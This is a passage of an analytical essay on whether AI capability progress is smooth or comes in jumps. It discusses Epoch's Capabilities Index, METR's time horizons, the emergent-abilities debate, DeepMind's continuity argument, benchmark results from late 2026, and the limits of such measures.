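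If those lines are right, AI progress both jumped and sped up. In Epoch's later figures, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 on the Capabilities Index on the day o1-mini came out, and the line for other models stood at 132.6. That 4.7-point jump equals about nine months of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year, while AI Impacts requires ten years of progress at the old rate for even a moderate jump. The faster rate mattered more, because two years at 14 points a year instead of 6 adds an extra 16 points.

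Even the nine months are uncertain. The line for reasoning models, extended backwards, meets the other line in early February 2024, so a bend at about that time, with no jump, would have left the leading models in almost the same place by 2025. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found such a bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. The rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, although Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. Among the first reasoning models, o1-mini scored 136.6, which was within the 90% range predicted from the old trend, and only the full version of o1, released in December 2024, was clearly above that range.

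Developers had also changed the inputs by giving models more computing power to answer each question and relying more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A jump in ability that follows a jump in inputs is compatible with the approximate continuity that Shah and colleagues assume.

Progress on Epoch's fourth measure, WeirdML V2, continued along a single straight line instead of speeding up. This test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not concentrated their training on this kind of task, which may explain the difference. Epoch also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and use the results as rewards for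 reinforcement learning. Progress at jobs without checkable answers may not have accelerated as much.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) concludes that AI progress from 2012 to 2025 had no inflection point. It bases this on a smooth line calculated from the growth of computing power and a known formula for how errors fall as computing power grows. Because the line does not plot test results, it could not have shown the acceleration that Epoch found.

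El Louadi also points out that annual gains on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose about fivefold. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit, as they do at the end of the narrow test in the table. His stronger point is that people, not AI systems, devised the main advances of the period. Reasoning models were one of those advances, so their arrival is weak evidence for an intelligence explosion even if it sped up progress.

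### How long a task AI can finish

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to how long the tasks took people.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
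|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%. In the January results, the horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's series to October 2024, just after the first reasoning models came out.

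These figures show very fast progress but no large jump. The horizon slightly more than doubled in the ten weeks between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The trend was one doubling every 89 days, so Opus 4.6 was a month or two ahead of it.

METR's measure has since stopped being much help. In May 2026, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and it has too few that take people several days. Models with true horizons of 20 and 200 hours might both pass nearly every task and get similar results, so METR could miss a large jump from this level.

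The 50% standard also makes the horizons sound more useful than they are. A company could not rely on a model with a 16-hour horizon to finish two days of work, because it would fail at about half of tasks that long.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

An earlier argument about jumps concerned making language models larger without otherwise changing them. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that larger models have but smaller ones lack, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some tasks, scores barely changed as models grew, then rose abruptly once the models passed a certain size.

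Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that apparent jumps in ability were mostly due to the scoring. In a review of the dispute, Shah and colleagues report that most of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, were on tasks that used multiple-choice questions or required an exact match with the correct answer. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets each digit right with the same probability. At 50% a digit, it gets the whole number right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80%, it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Marking only complete answers therefore makes a gradual improvement in digit accuracy look abrupt. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to scores that gave credit for nearly correct answers, progress became smoother and easier to predict.

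This explains why the curves bend, but the bend can still matter. For example, a bank can't use an account number with one wrong digit. Shah and colleagues accept that people often care about the all-or-nothing result and that researchers may not be able to predict it from the smoother measure. They also suspect that hindsight plays a part, because researchers may find the smooth measure only after the abrupt improvement has surprised them.

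Later studies examined whether researchers could have predicted the jumps. Ruan and colleagues found in 2024 that some of the original cases looked abrupt because researchers had tested only about five models across a very wide range of sizes. With results from more models, they could predict many of the abilities that Wei's team had called emergent. In the same year, Schaeffer's team identified another problem with multiple-choice tests, where a model's score depends on how it divides its remaining confidence among the wrong answers.

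The most worrying kind of emergence would take a model from guessing to near-perfect performance in one step. Shah and colleagues searched for cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% and found only a few. GPT-3 made such a jump on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 made one on Hindsight Neglect, a task researchers had chosen because language models did badly on it. Each improvement followed an increase in training computation of roughly tenfold or more. Most reported jumps were smaller than 50 percentage points.

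So the abrupt improvements were real on the measures people used, but they were weak evidence that a model's general ability had jumped. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a harder test, have since made a larger jump, and the same two questions apply: was a smoother measure rising all along, and was anyone tracking it at the time?

### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

Shah and colleagues use this history to support their assumption of approximate continuity. They cite AI Impacts' finding that large jumps are rare, and argue that a heavily funded field should advance smoothly because thousands of researchers work on many separate parts of the problem. If an AI system needs all the parts, a breakthrough in one is limited by the rest. If some parts can substitute for others, total progress is the sum of many contributions, so unusually fast progress in one area makes little difference.

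The evidence from broad tests fits this argument, although some of it is rough. One study predicted total scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU after a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. A model forecast to score 60% could therefore score 40% or 80%, so surprises are still possible. Another study predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Ruan and colleagues found that three underlying factors explained most of the variation in models' scores on eight common tests. The most important factor, which looks something like general competence, rose smoothly as computing power grew 100,000-fold.

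Shah and colleagues can tolerate a sudden improvement if it is not too large or too frequent and stays within a narrow range of abilities. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 test these limits. A rise from 30% to 99.9% in six weeks would be close to the leap from incapable to reliable that they hope not to see, although ARC Prize measured the two scores on different harnesses. The improvement was narrow enough to meet the last condition, because Astra moved the broad indexes only a little.

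Shah and colleagues had also foreseen the problem with harnesses, the software surrounding a model. Most academic studies keep this software fixed while varying model size, so they may miss jumps that come from using a model in a new way. The researchers worry that an outsider could discover a technique that made models already in public use much more capable overnight, before anyone had tested them for safety.

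Shah and colleagues' evidence mostly concerns larger versions of familiar systems, which limits how far it applies. They consider it unlikely, but do not rule out, that a radically different training technique could suddenly improve on everything before it, and they accept that they would then have to rethink their approach. They call the evidence for approximate continuity "relatively robust", which is fair for the methods developers use now. But if Byrnes is right that the decisive algorithm is still missing, studies of today's models provide little evidence about what will happen when someone finds it.

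### The models of November 2026

The newest models have brought more uneven gains. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, which tests how well a model controls a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.1, released about two months earlier, had scored 27.6%. On FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, the score rose much less, from 56.3% to 69.9%. RoboDojo's rise is still larger after allowing for the shape of the curve, since the odds of success rose almost fivefold on the robot test but less than twofold on the programming test. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 improved even on robot tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do.

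OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, improved more evenly. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and by 6.2 points on GDPval v2, a set of longer projects in fields such as consulting and finance. It also cost less than a third as much to run on Agents' Last Exam, so a company that could not afford the earlier model might notice a bigger change than the scores indicate.

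The broad indexes have kept rising, perhaps faster than before. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index with 65, compared with 53 for the joint leaders in early September. That is a large gain for little more than two months, but other models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, held the lead in between, so the record rose in several steps. Artificial Analysis also sometimes revises its index, so scores from different versions may not be comparable.

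The website Globaia lists an undated record score of 174 on Epoch's index. Epoch's trend gave a range of 165 to 175 for late November, so 174 would be high but within it. Globaia's figures may not match Epoch's scale, though, because Globaia lists GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch's September table lists the original version at 126.

### What the measures can miss

Only a fairly large jump would be obvious on Epoch's index. The 90% range for a leading model's score usually extends about three points either way, which is more than two months of progress. The index also includes only models that outsiders can test, so it would miss any progress that a company kept private.

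Leading tests also often reach their ceiling within two years, after which they can't measure further progress. Sarma and colleagues report that material from widely used tests has appeared in training data, which can raise a model's score without making it more capable. They recommend tests with new questions every month, tests that stay secret, and monitoring designed to detect discontinuities rather than only extend trends. A forecaster who follows several imperfect measures is less likely to mistake the quirks of one test for a jump in AI.

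It is especially hard to tell from any of these scores when AI will become good enough for a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. As with the contract-reviewing system imagined earlier, a model could pass that standard after a few more points of steady progress, without anything unusual appearing on the index.
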